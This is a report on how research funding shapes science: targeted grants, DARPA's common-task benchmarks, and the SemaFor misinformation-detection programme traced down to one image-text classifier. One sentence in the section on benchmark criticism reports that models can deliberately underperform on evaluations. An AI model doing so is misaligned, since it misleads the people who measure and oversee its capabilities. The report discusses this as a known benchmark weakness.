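RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* reports no clear evidence from Norway or Switzerland that targeted grants lead to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than untargeted ones. Researchers changed focus gradually and by similar amounts with both kinds of grant.

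*Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, compares how much researchers changed topics under targeted programmes with the usual rate of change under untargeted ones. The data cover 100 targeted programmes with over 10,000 grants and 70 untargeted programmes with over 80,000, from the Norwegian and Swiss research councils and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. For each grant, the team gathered the lead researcher's papers from before and after the award and measured the change in the researcher's tendency to publish in each topic.

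Most researchers publish too few papers for a simple before-and-after comparison to be reliable. Someone who wrote one paper in ten on a topic before the grant and three in ten afterwards may have changed direction, or the difference may be due to chance. Brady and colleagues therefore used a statistical adjustment that keeps small numbers of papers from producing large apparent shifts.

Three differences in method could explain much of the disagreement with the energy study. Popp and colleagues measured movement towards the topic of a particular grant, whereas the RoRI team measured how much researchers' topics changed overall. The RoRI team also compared winners of targeted grants with other grant winners, who may use untargeted money to try something new. Finally, the teams defined topics differently. Popp and colleagues compared texts, so a scientist who adopts the funder's vocabulary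 will seem to have moved. The RoRI team grouped papers by who cites whom, so a paper with new vocabulary but the same references would probably stay in the same group.

RoRI found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' wider output shifted little. A hydrologist, for example, might write four papers on flood warnings for a targeted programme but remain a groundwater specialist, with 20 papers on that subject in the same years. RoRI cautions that targeted funding may also have effects that publications don't capture, such as patents and contracts, and that programmes labelled "targeted" vary widely.

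Targeted and untargeted money may also pay for much the same research. Madsen's doctoral dissertation, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (2021), examines how competitive funding affects what researchers study. One of its papers, *The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice*, covers 65,000 grants from seven UK research councils and fifteen Danish funders. Madsen found that targeted schemes and investigator-led grants produced overlapping research, and that private funders' priorities aligned with what the public councils funded. The best-funded researchers worked mainly on the topics and disciplines that were most successful at winning money.

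The overlap has two plausible explanations. Researchers may be using targeted schemes to pay for work they would have done anyway, in which case the targeting achieves little. Or priorities may spread from one funder to another until researchers propose the favoured topics even in open competitions, in which case targeting influences more research than it funds. The comparison is consistent with both explanations. Either way, research covers a narrower range of topics if many funders back the same subjects and the same people. Madsen cites studies from several countries in which about 10% of researchers and institutions receive 40% of the money.

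### What applicants promise and what they publish

Evidence from European health research distinguishes between proposals and results. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 26,510 projects. They came from the European Union's Framework Programmes, where policymakers choose the topics of calls; the European Research Council, where scientists choose the topics; and three NIH schemes for collaborative research.

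The researchers sorted projects into five kinds: basic biomedical research, treatment, diagnosis and screening, risk factors in populations, and health policy and management. They classified 50 projects by hand, ten of each kind, and used these as the starting point for a program that classified the rest from their titles and abstracts. They also analysed the resulting publications.

Between 2008 and 2021, the EU pressed for research closer to patients and health systems. Project descriptions under its topic-based calls shifted markedly that way, while projects funded by the European Research Council and two of the NIH schemes stayed mostly with basic biology. The publications from the EU's topic-based projects changed only moderately, and basic biomedical research remained central to them.

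Applicants may have described laboratory work in terms of patient benefit and then carried on with it. There are also more innocent explanations. A project may combine one clinical trial with five laboratories, and the laboratories will publish sooner and more often. Work on health systems may lead to guidelines or software that no publication database records. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues conclude only that the priorities partly carried over into the results.

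Researchers also change direction after winning grants. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists for *Why researchers change direction* and found that such changes were common before publication. The causes included failed experiments, chance findings and new collaborators, and several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID work. Coburn concludes that funders who want to change the direction of research will probably need to do more than target their money, for example by tolerating failure and supporting collaboration. Twenty-one interviews can't establish how often each cause operates, but they suggest that a difference between a proposal and the resulting paper is weak evidence of bad faith.

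### How a topic can grow while few people move

These findings are compatible because a topic can grow without established researchers moving into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health agency funds research on false claims about vaccines, and papers on the subject rise from 100 a year to 160. The extra 60 might come from the following sources.

| Source of the extra papers | Papers a year | Did established researchers change direction? |
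|---|---|---|
| Groups already on the topic win grants and hire | 25 | No |
| Doctoral students and other newcomers start on the topic | 15 | No |
| Groups in neighbouring fields describe existing work in the call's terms | 15 | No |
| Groups leave another subject | 5 | Yes |

The literature has grown by 60%, but only five of the new papers come from established researchers who changed direction. A funder counting papers could therefore truthfully report a large effect, even though an economist following individual careers could find a small one.

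Selection, the first row, has the strongest support, because Myers found that researchers' decisions to apply depended heavily on how close a request was to their existing work. A grant can still be useful when it goes to people already working on the subject. A group that already studies vaccine rumours may do twice as much with twice the money, and may do it better than newcomers would.

The evidence on whether targeted money attracts newcomers is mixed. Popp and colleagues found the largest shift under the programme that sought out newcomers. In Myers's NIH data, however, new investigators made up about 20% of the targeted applications and 26% of the open ones, so an ordinary request did not attract a larger share of them. Targeted money may also draw in students, an effect that studies of established scientists miss. In *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*, Dugoua (2025) points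 out that economic models of clean energy often assume a fixed supply of researchers. Dugoua is using doctoral dissertations from 1980 to 2020 to examine whether Department of Energy funding increases that supply. If it does, the effect of a call may take years to appear, because students must first finish their doctorates.

Relabelling is the hardest route to measure, and the European health study is suggestive at best. Relabelling need not be dishonest, since an expert on how rumours spread may have studied vaccine misinformation for years without using the term, and a funding call gives them a reason to start using it. But it affects measurement in a way that the other routes may not. A group that built a dataset of food safety rumours, labelled "confirmed" or "unconfirmed", might offer it as a misinformation dataset. The funder's category would then include a distinction the group had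 drawn for another purpose, and an unconfirmed rumour that turned out to be true could be classed with lies.

### Whether computing is cheaper to redirect

The causal estimates come from biomedicine and energy. The Norwegian, Swiss, UK and Danish comparisons cover a wider range of funding, but they don't measure how much money it takes to move a computer scientist from studying one harm to studying another, so what follows is inference.

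Changing topics should be easier in some ways in computing, where there are no animals to house and no reagents to order. A researcher who trains classifiers to detect spam can download a set of labelled health posts and reuse most of their code within days. Coefficient Giving also observed that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier, which means that a newcomer needs less preparation. OpenAI's mental health call drew over 1,000 applications in under three weeks, which would be surprising if every applicant had needed a new laboratory. However, this is better evidence that applying was easy than that changing topics was, since applicants could have been working on mental health already.

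Other obstacles remain. Someone who wants to measure whether a model could help a person make a biological weapon needs biologists, and someone who studies private messages needs a platform's permission to see them. Experiments on the largest models require expensive computing time. Researchers in any field also have reputations, collaborators and tastes, which contributed to the cost that Myers estimated. We therefore shouldn't apply the fourfold figure to AI safety or assume that the right figure is close to one.

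A text-based score could also exaggerate how far computer scientists move. The spam researcher's new paper would score as far from the old ones because it would be full of rare words such as "vaccine" and "infertility", even though the method had hardly changed. The same score might show little movement for a team that kept its topic but replaced a classifier with two years of interviews. That change may matter more to a funder that cares how researchers measure a harm.

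Researchers who can easily move into a field can also easily leave it. In his 2024 slides, Myers discusses a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists put too little effort into technologies that nobody will pay for yet. Myers notes that the difficulty of switching fields works against this, because researchers stuck in an unfashionable field are still there if it later becomes valuable. A virologist with a laboratory full of equipment for one family of viruses has a reason to stay when the grants end, whereas a computer scientist who took up vaccine misinformation in two weeks could drop it as quickly.

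## How funders came to pay for scores

A funder can also influence research by deciding how to score it, without asking anyone to change topic. DARPA, the US defence research agency, began doing this with speech recognition in the 1980s. The procedure spread through AI research, and many current benchmarks for misinformation and AI safety follow parts of it.

### How a common task works

Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a speech researcher at IBM, calls the procedure the common task method. Researchers organise their work around a shared dataset, a shared score and a hidden test set. For a speech task, the steps are roughly these:

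1. The sponsor chooses a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing spoken questions about naval ships.
2. It gives every team the same training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts.
3. It keeps other recordings hidden, so that no team can fit its program to the answers.
4. It fixes a metric before anyone competes.
5. A referee runs the test and ranks the entries.
6. The sponsor looks at the results when it decides what to fund next.

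The usual metric for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words in the correct transcript

Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, gives the example "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" from the naval task. A program that writes "was" for "were" makes one error in eight words, a rate of 12.5%. A program that writes "May 1st" for "May 3rd" has the same error rate, but an officer who relied on it would get the count for the wrong day.

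According to Pallett's *NIST-DARPA Interagency Agreement*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinated the speech data and tests for DARPA, so the evaluator was not one of the competitors.

### Why DARPA wanted a test

DARPA's early AI grants came with few conditions. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, quote the motto of J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's first computing programmes: "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million, and for three decades it sent grants of two to three million dollars a year to a few elite universities. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the agency's programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the presenter seemed and how other grant holders reacted.

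In the early 1970s, researchers had to explain the military uses of their projects. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, recalled that DARPA's staff found these explanations so poor that they wrote their own and attached them to the proposals, without the researchers ever seeing the text. A historian who read only DARPA's files might conclude that military goals had shaped the proposals, when the staff had added them afterwards.

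By the late 1980s, AI's funders had lost patience with inflated promises, and speech recognition had had a bad reputation for longer. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, had chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter, Pierce compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems but nobody gained any sure knowledge from them, and wrote that "the work has been an experience, not an experiment." Liberman credits Jelinek's group at IBM with a solution, which was to compare programs on fixed data and score them automatically.

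In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest on data the entrants had not seen. The winner would get the grant, and every entrant would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987. It began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud", according to the abstract of a talk at an American Association for the Advancement of Science meeting (AAAS, 2011).

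*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes DARPA as a middleman between researchers, who sell technology, and the defence department, which buys it. Both sides objected to Wayne's idea at first. Buyers repeated Pierce's mocking remark about gasoline, and researchers said they felt like they were back in first grade.

Two programs competed in 1987. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had written rules about language, while the company BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates from recordings which words most probably produced a given sound. BBN won narrowly, and the statistical approach won clearly the following year, when five more teams entered. Linguists had dismissed the approach as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's program, but the results were hard for either side to dispute.

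Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own programs every hour, and small improvements accumulated. Liberman adds that DARPA could use this gradual progress to justify stable funding for decades, even without a major commercial product. Some groups found the contests so useful that they took part without a grant, so DARPA's choice of task also directed work it did not pay for.

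### The dispute over yearly metrics

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Senior researchers remembered early DARPA funding as "patient money", with no deliverables or statement of work. They demonstrated small systems, and colleagues judged each one by whether any machine had done such a thing before. This worked while the field was small enough for everyone to know each other.

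One participant credited the later emphasis on numbers to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, and described the new attitude as "show me the metrics". Teams now had to report their scores every year. Other participants credited Wayne and Sears, so the change probably came in stages, first in a few speech and language programmes and later as a general condition of funding.

The participants disagreed sharply about whether this helped. Some regretted that ideas that score badly at first had lost funding, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. (A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units; today's leading AI models are very large neural networks.) Others said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas and helped the field abandon poorly performing techniques that people admired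 for their "elegance".

Interviews can't settle this because the participants were recalling events from decades earlier. The team also found some participants through other participants' recommendations, so researchers who left because of the metrics were less likely to be in the sample. The complaint about neural networks has another possible explanation. Koch and Peterson report that these networks were slow and difficult to train on the computers of the time, so even a more patient funder might have waited many years for results.

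### Did shared tests produce a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking eventually narrowed AI research to one approach, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop. Once reviewers treat the top score as the main sign of a contribution, the safest career choice is to make small changes to the current best system. Researchers then have little reason to work on a method that is easier to explain, or needs less data, but scores lower.

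Their evidence includes 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning began to grow rapidly in 2013, while output on the other methods stayed flat, so those methods made up a shrinking share of a growing field. The turning point was a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, which a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000.

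DARPA's benchmark tests were at most one of the reasons the field narrowed. Researchers competed on benchmarks for 25 years before AlexNet, and in that time they took up decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and several other methods. Koch and Peterson explain that these methods were about equally accurate, and that reviewers also valued theory and the ability to learn from less data. The field narrowed when graphics chips and large datasets let one method outperform the others, and when technology companies that could afford both overtook the government as its main funders.

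Defenders of shared tests also cite the ImageNet contest. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and suggests that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept it. On this account, a shared test helped an unpopular method gain acceptance, as the 1987 contest had for BBN's method. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarking with much of AI's progress, so they don't call the monoculture a failure.

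These accounts can be reconciled, because a shared test helps outsiders whose method already works but does little for those whose method will work only in ten years, when computers are faster. Neural networks still needed faster computers in the 1990s, but by 2012 they worked well enough to benefit from shared tests. Church, who had helped lead the revival of statistical methods in language research, later wrote that it had succeeded so well that "now there is no longer much room for anything else".

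Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, criticizes "benchmark myopia," in which a team changes several parts of a system at once and the score rises, but nobody learns which change helped or why. Diaz-Rodriguez would keep benchmarks as instruments for testing ideas. Koch and Peterson also predicted that the monoculture would spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015, deep learning and AI have grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers, while older statistical methods such as linear regression have stagnated or lagged behind. That fits the prediction, but scientists may have adopted deep learning simply because they found it useful.

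### Which harms fit the method

The monoculture dispute is about methods, but a funder that names a harm also has to worry about whether the harm decreases. DARPA wanted accurate transcripts, and the word error rate comes close to measuring that. A sponsor concerned about misinformation wants fewer people to be misled, and scores on a hidden test set of posts can't show whether that has happened. To run a common task, someone has to divide the harm into items and decide the right answer to each before the contest starts.

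Speech researchers also narrowed their task so that it could be scored. *Beyond Class A*, by Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues, reports that when DARPA moved on to spoken questions about air travel, the participants agreed to several constraints for the first trial, including limiting the task to database queries. A program's answer to "Which flights leave Boston before noon?" can easily be checked against a timetable, unlike its answer to "Which flight should I take?"

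People may disagree about the right answer even for simple items. Church and Hestness show a photograph for which "baseball cap", "cap", "green hat", "hat" and "head" are all reasonable labels, but the test accepts only one. When people label words by part of speech, they agree with each other about as often as they agree with programs, so a higher score may reflect a closer match to one person's opinion. Organisers can accept several answers, as they do in machine translation, or ask judges to assess the programs' answers afterwards. Both cost money, and Church and Hestness note that funding for better part-of-speech labels has been hard to raise because the business case is weak.

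Disagreement among labelers can also disappear from the published score. Suppose three people label 1,000 health posts as true or false and agree on 700. The team keeps only those 700, and a classifier labels 95% of them correctly. If it matches the majority view on 60% of the other 300, its accuracy on the full set is 84.5%. The team would report 95%, and the benchmark would leave out the posts moderators are likely to find hardest.

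Some harms resist the method more than others:

| Harm | Possible test item | What a team would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a news photograph | One image, altered or genuine | Images with a known history |
| Someone promotes a false cure | One post, true or false | Medical evidence that settles the question |
| Experts disagree about a treatment, and a post takes one side | One post, with no agreed label | A way to score disagreement |
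| Accurate but one-sided stories put a reader off a vaccine over a year | None, since no single story is false | A year of reading records and the reader's decision |
| Millions of people each trust doctors slightly less | None | Repeated surveys and a comparison group |

DARPA's later work on media forensics dealt with harms like the one in the first row. A team could not produce a labelled dataset for the harms in the last two rows in time for a yearly review, however serious those harms are.

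The method can sometimes cover slow outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how young people's lives would turn out. The organisers could run it because researchers had already followed the families for years. Every program predicted poorly, perhaps because these outcomes are hard to predict, or because the sample was too small or lacked the right information. A funder could set up a similar contest on the effects of misinformation, but it would first have to pay for a years-long study.

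### When a score supports a claim about harm

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a psychological test. They write the reasoning from a score as

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Wider conclusions require more assumptions.

Take the loose classifier from the start of this report, which caught 90 of the 100 false posts in a health benchmark. Its error on those posts is an average:

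R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of posts, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's label for post i, and yᵢ is the correct label. The term ℓ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, so the error is 10/100, or 10%.

The narrowest conclusion is that the classifier would miss about 10% of other false posts from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together are enough to support this conclusion, though weaker ones may also be enough: the developers did not use the test posts in training, the posts are independent samples from the population in question, and there are enough of them. With 100 false posts, the usual 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so another classifier that caught 86 of them might be just as good.

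A company that wants to use the classifier on another platform, or for rumours about a new disease, needs evidence that the new posts resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. To say that the classifier detects "health misinformation", the team must also defend its choice of posts and its labelling rule as a fair representation of that concept. Whether the classifier reduces harm depends on what the platform does with flagged posts and whether readers then make better decisions, and the test measures neither. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend that researchers state the conclusion they want, list its conditions, look for evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion accordingly.

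Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, noticed a large gap between how systems performed in standard contests and how they performed on the tasks sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call this Godfrey's gap and blame it partly on the assumption that future data will look like the training data. For example, if a classifier was trained on vaccine posts from 2018, its training data contains no rumours about COVID vaccines.

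Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which was as accurate as it had been on data labelled by experts. In their own interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against them, a low score could stop a company from deploying a model but a high score did not guarantee deployment, which is sensible when a test covers only part of a job.

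*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks. The problems include tests that are poor measures of what they claim to measure, developers who game them, and models that can deliberately underperform on them. One study cited in the review found that scores on AI safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a model's general capabilities. A funder could therefore credit a grant with improving safety when the team had only switched to a newer model. Because the review covers only critical work, it is a good guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks but not to how often problems occur. Their frequency also matters outside research, since the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

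### How far a dataset travels

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied which datasets machine learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Koch's 2023 summary of the study, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, puts the sample at 43,140 papers. Researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and they often borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Across the field, researchers concentrated on datasets from a few elite institutions.

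A grant for a dataset has wide influence only if the dataset becomes one of the few popular ones. Even then, the laboratory that chose the labels may have more influence than the funder.

That study ends before ChatGPT. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers a later period but a much smaller field, examining 204 papers on data about students and teaching. Of the 172 open datasets in those papers, 116 (67.4%) had already appeared elsewhere. But the papers used open datasets 286 times in all, so the average dataset appeared fewer than twice. One dataset that had won a prize in a neighbouring field appeared only once. Researchers in this field reuse data heavily but don't concentrate on a few datasets, so the concentration that Koch and colleagues found may not hold everywhere.

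Withdrawing a dataset doesn't necessarily end its use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes one that went offline in June 2019 after journalists and researchers drew attention to it. People could still download copies and derivatives, and scientists were still using them in publications.

The same survey describes the Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, which came from medical research in a Native American community. Machine learning researchers have used it thousands of times as a practice problem for classifiers. Taking part in research had not significantly reduced the community's obesity or diabetes. The researchers who reused the data weren't trying to treat anyone, so the lack of improvement is no evidence that their classifiers failed. But counting their papers as diabetes research would greatly overstate how much work had gone into the disease.

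## One programme traced from topic list to classifier

DARPA funded research on falsified media through Media Forensics (MediFor), from 2016 to 2020, and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), from 2020 to 2024. Both programmes used the common task method. DARPA published much of its planning for SemaFor, and a team at the University of California, Berkeley, described how it built a dataset and a classifier for one of the programme's tests. Readers can therefore follow one harm category from DARPA's topic list to a score and see who made most of the choices.

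### Doctored photographs

According to *MediFor*, DARPA's web page for the programme, the US government used to get its images from collection systems it could trust. Then phones and digital cameras let people everywhere share pictures, and editing software let even unskilled users alter them. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) gives the example of a missile test photograph Iran produced in 2008, which American newspapers ran on their front pages before anyone discovered it was a Photoshop hoax. Analysts had few commercial tools for spotting such edits and relied on experience, a process DARPA called "more art than science".

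NIST, which had coordinated DARPA's speech tests, also ran the tests for MediFor. Programs scored each image on how likely it was to have been manipulated, and could also mark the altered pixels. To know the right answers, the organisers started with originals of known history and had people edit them with software that logged every step. The 2019 image test had more than 16,000 images from over 700 of these logs, according to NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge*.

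NIST counted any deliberate modification as manipulation. DARPA had acknowledged that people make many edits for fun or art, and only some for propaganda or misinformation, but the labels did not separate the two. Removing a lamp post from a holiday photograph and adding a missile to a photograph of a launch both produce a "manipulated" image. This broad definition suits an analyst who needs to know whether to rely on a picture, but it also allows a program to score well without being any better at finding propaganda than at finding cosmetic edits.

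The programme's influence went beyond its own tests. NIST lists more than a dozen datasets from MediFor's research teams, including FaceForensics++, which has 1,000 original videos and 4,000 forged ones. In *Learning Transformation-Aware Embeddings for Image Forensics* (2020), Bharati, Moreira and colleagues wrote that most recent research on media forensics was related to MediFor through its challenges and datasets. Most of them worked at the University of Notre Dame, which had supplied one of those datasets, so they were writing as participants in the programme.

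### From altered pixels to false stories

By 2019 DARPA expected forgers to get past detectors that look for statistical traces in the pixels, because hiding such traces takes only a little extra data or computing. DARPA's *SemaFor* proposes looking instead for errors of meaning, such as the mismatched earrings that image generators of the time sometimes gave a face. A forger would have to get every such detail right, because a defender would need to find only one mistake.

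Programme manager Matt Turek presented the plan to possible applicants in slides titled *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019). They define three tasks, which Turek illustrated with an invented news story about a violent protest at the US Capitol over cuts to Social Security:

- **Detection** means deciding whether someone has falsified the item. The text describes a violent crowd on a rainy day, but in the recording a speaker welcomes people on a "beautiful spring day".
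- **Attribution** means checking whether the item comes from its supposed source. The named author is a technology reporter who doesn't cover such events, and the vocabulary suggests another writer.
- **Characterisation** means deciding whether someone falsified the item with malicious intent. Here the signs are the number of inconsistencies and the unsupported word "violent".

Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media "to create a negative real-world reaction", such as by making a story more polarising and more likely to go viral. This was the closest the programme's definitions came to describing harm. The other two tasks don't require checking whether a story is true. For example, one attribution tool in SemaFor's *About Analytic Catalog* assigns an article to one of 30 news outlets based on how the outlet compresses its images.

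DARPA divided the work among contractors, whom DARPA (2021) named in an announcement:

| Job | Contractors | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, attribution and characterisation | Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International, UC Berkeley | Algorithms, and the data to train them |
| Integration | Lockheed Martin | A prototype that combined the scores and explained them to analysts |
| Evaluation | PAR Government Systems | Test data, metrics and regular tests |
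| Threats and challenge problems | Accenture Federal Services, Google/Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, Systems & Technology Research | New falsification techniques and forecasts of what adversaries might do |

The evaluator could not also build detectors or the prototype. SRI's contract alone was worth $11 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

DARPA set the targets before it chose the teams. In the first phase, detectors had to catch 80% of falsified items while wrongly flagging no more than 10% of genuine ones. The targets tightened to 85% and 8% in the second phase, and to 90% and 5% in the third. Attribution had the same targets. For comparison, Turek put people's success rate at spotting deepfakes (convincing AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio) at 60%.

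DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) listed the programme's main intended users as intelligence agencies, the defence department and law enforcement, with social media platforms as a possible addition. It also said that the programme would focus on English and that the teams building detectors would have to provide their own training data, both of which mattered for the datasets that followed.

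### How misinformation became a mismatch

One of SemaFor's tests was the Image-Text Inconsistency Detection challenge. *Twitter-COMMs* (Biamby, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes Berkeley's entry. The challenge covered Twitter posts from a broad range of countries about COVID-19, climate change and military vehicles. Entrants had to label each post "pristine" if its picture and text were consistent, or "falsified" if they were not.

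This is a reasonable way to make one kind of misinformation testable. People often mislead others by putting a false caption on a real photograph, which costs almost nothing. The team cites a photo of sleeping members of Britain's House of Lords that someone had passed off as a photo of US senators. The photo was unedited, so a program that detects edits would not flag it.

The team first searched for tweets using simple COVID-19 and climate terms, but this brought in many irrelevant posts, such as people mentioning the pandemic while writing about working from home. The team then combined each topic with 19 search terms, the same ones SemaFor's data team had used to collect the test set. These included "vaccination", "crops" and "floods", but also "ICBM", "military parade" and "show of force", so a defence sponsor's interests had entered even the searches for tweets about a disease. In a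 third round, the team collected posts from about 7,000 news organisations.

Tweets about military vehicles were harder to collect, because a search for "tank" also found fish tanks and tank tops. The team searched for the names of particular vehicles and aircraft instead, and trained a separate classifier to discard irrelevant pictures. The final dataset contained 884,331 tweets, nearly all in English and each with at least one image. Of these, 64.5% were about COVID-19, 24% about climate change and 11.5% about military vehicles.

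The classifier also needed falsified examples to learn from. The team found it difficult to collect real miscaptioned images in large numbers, so it made its own by swapping pictures between tweets, in two ways:

1. For a **random mismatch**, a program kept a tweet's text and attached a picture chosen at random, usually from the same topic. In one example, a caption about polar bears got a picture of cars.
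2. For a **hard mismatch**, the program found the other tweet with the most similar text and took its picture. In one example, a caption about "droughts, fires and floods" got a picture of flooded homes.

The programme produced 341,953 random mismatches and 892,343 hard ones. Each went into the training set with a matching pristine example, for a total of almost 2.5 million pairs.

The flooded-homes example shows how far these labels can be from the ordinary meaning of misinformation. The pair counts as falsified because the picture came from another tweet, yet it would mislead hardly anyone. A false claim could also be labelled pristine, because the team gave that label to every tweet it had collected without checking the tweet's claims. If someone had posted that a vaccine causes infertility, with a photograph of that vaccine, the classifier would have learned from the post as a genuine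 example. The team had chosen its search terms partly to find newsworthy subjects that attract propaganda, although the posts from news organisations probably made outright falsehoods rarer.

### Training the classifier

The team built its classifier on CLIP, an existing model that turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers. CLIP's developers had trained it so that the lists are similar when the image and caption belong together. If the image's numbers are u₁ to uₙ and the caption's are v₁ to vₙ, the two scores that the team compared are

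baseline score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

trained score = g(u₁v₁, u₂v₂, …, uₙvₙ)

The baseline, CLIP with no further training, adds up the products, and a low total suggests a mismatch. In the trained version, a classifier g learns from the examples how much weight to give each product. The team also adjusted CLIP's upper layers. Training on the full set took eight days on ten graphics cards.

The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on how the mismatched pairs were made. In a trial with 500,000 training pairs, it was 92% to 94% accurate on random mismatches, depending on the topic, but only 75% to 80% accurate on hard ones, so testing on random mismatches alone would have made it look more accurate. Training on more hard mismatches improved accuracy on those but could reduce it on random ones, so the team settled on three hard mismatches for every random one.

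### What the scores mean

Biamby and colleagues tested the classifier on three sets of posts. They generated the first automatically, as they had the training data. For the other two, PAR, Syracuse University and the University of Colorado Denver had people introduce inconsistencies into real news items and tweets. The Berkeley team could see the news set, but the Twitter set was hidden from them. The table gives the share of falsified items that each version caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

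| Test set | Falsified items | Caught by the baseline | Caught after training | Genuine items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mismatches | 13,276 | 74% | 80% | about 1,328 of 13,276 |
| Hidden Twitter set | 122 | 76% (93) | 88% (107) | about 11 of 114 |
| News set | 256 | 29% (73) | 42% (108) | about 111 of 1,112 |

Training on automatic mismatches helped the classifier find inconsistencies that people had made, which the team could not have taken for granted. The team's entry ranked first of ten on the programme's leaderboard. But the improvement on the hidden set amounts to 14 extra tweets, and with only 122 falsified tweets, the usual margin of error on the 88% is about six percentage points either way.

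The team also knew the hidden set's three topics in advance and had searched Twitter with the evaluators' own terms, though it didn't know details such as the mix of photographs and graphics, the writing styles or the kinds of author. The score therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would handle rumours on an unannounced topic.

The news result is much worse. The classifier missed more than half of the falsified items, and about half of the items it flagged were genuine. One possible reason is that it was trained on tweets, which are shorter and more casual than news captions. That can't fully explain the gap, because the baseline wasn't trained on the team's tweets and also did far worse on news. The inconsistencies in the news set were probably harder to spot. The classifier met SemaFor's first-phase target of 80% on Twitter but reached only about half of it on news.

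Both sets also contained a much higher proportion of falsified items than a platform would normally see. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts have a false caption, and that the classifier performs as well as it did on the hidden Twitter set. It would catch 877 of the 1,000 miscaptioned posts and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine ones. An analyst might still find it useful, since 8% of the flagged posts would be miscaptioned, compared with 1% of all posts, but a platform that deleted every flagged post would remove about eleven genuine posts for every miscaptioned one.

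Biamby and colleagues acknowledge that none of the test items was real misinformation, though they consider the hand-made items much more representative of it than their own automatically generated mismatches. The people who made the hand-made items were preparing a test and weren't trying to deceive readers. A propagandist might choose a picture that suits the false caption well, and this classifier performs worst on that kind of case.

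### Who left out what

DARPA set out to counter "disinformation attacks", but the programme's work was narrowed to a score for mismatched tweets, which leaves out much of that threat. DARPA chose some of the omissions, and the researchers made others to keep the job manageable.

| What dropped out | The sponsor's part | The researchers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | DARPA focused the programme on English | They searched for English tweets |
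| American posts | The programme aimed to use non-US data | They filtered by country, with limited success |
| Elections and most political rumour | The topic list did not include them | They kept to the list |
| False claims with fitting pictures | The challenge covered only inconsistency | They labelled every collected tweet as pristine |
| Real miscaptioned posts | The evaluators made the test items by hand | They generated the training items automatically |
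| Harm to readers | No target measured it | They did not measure it |

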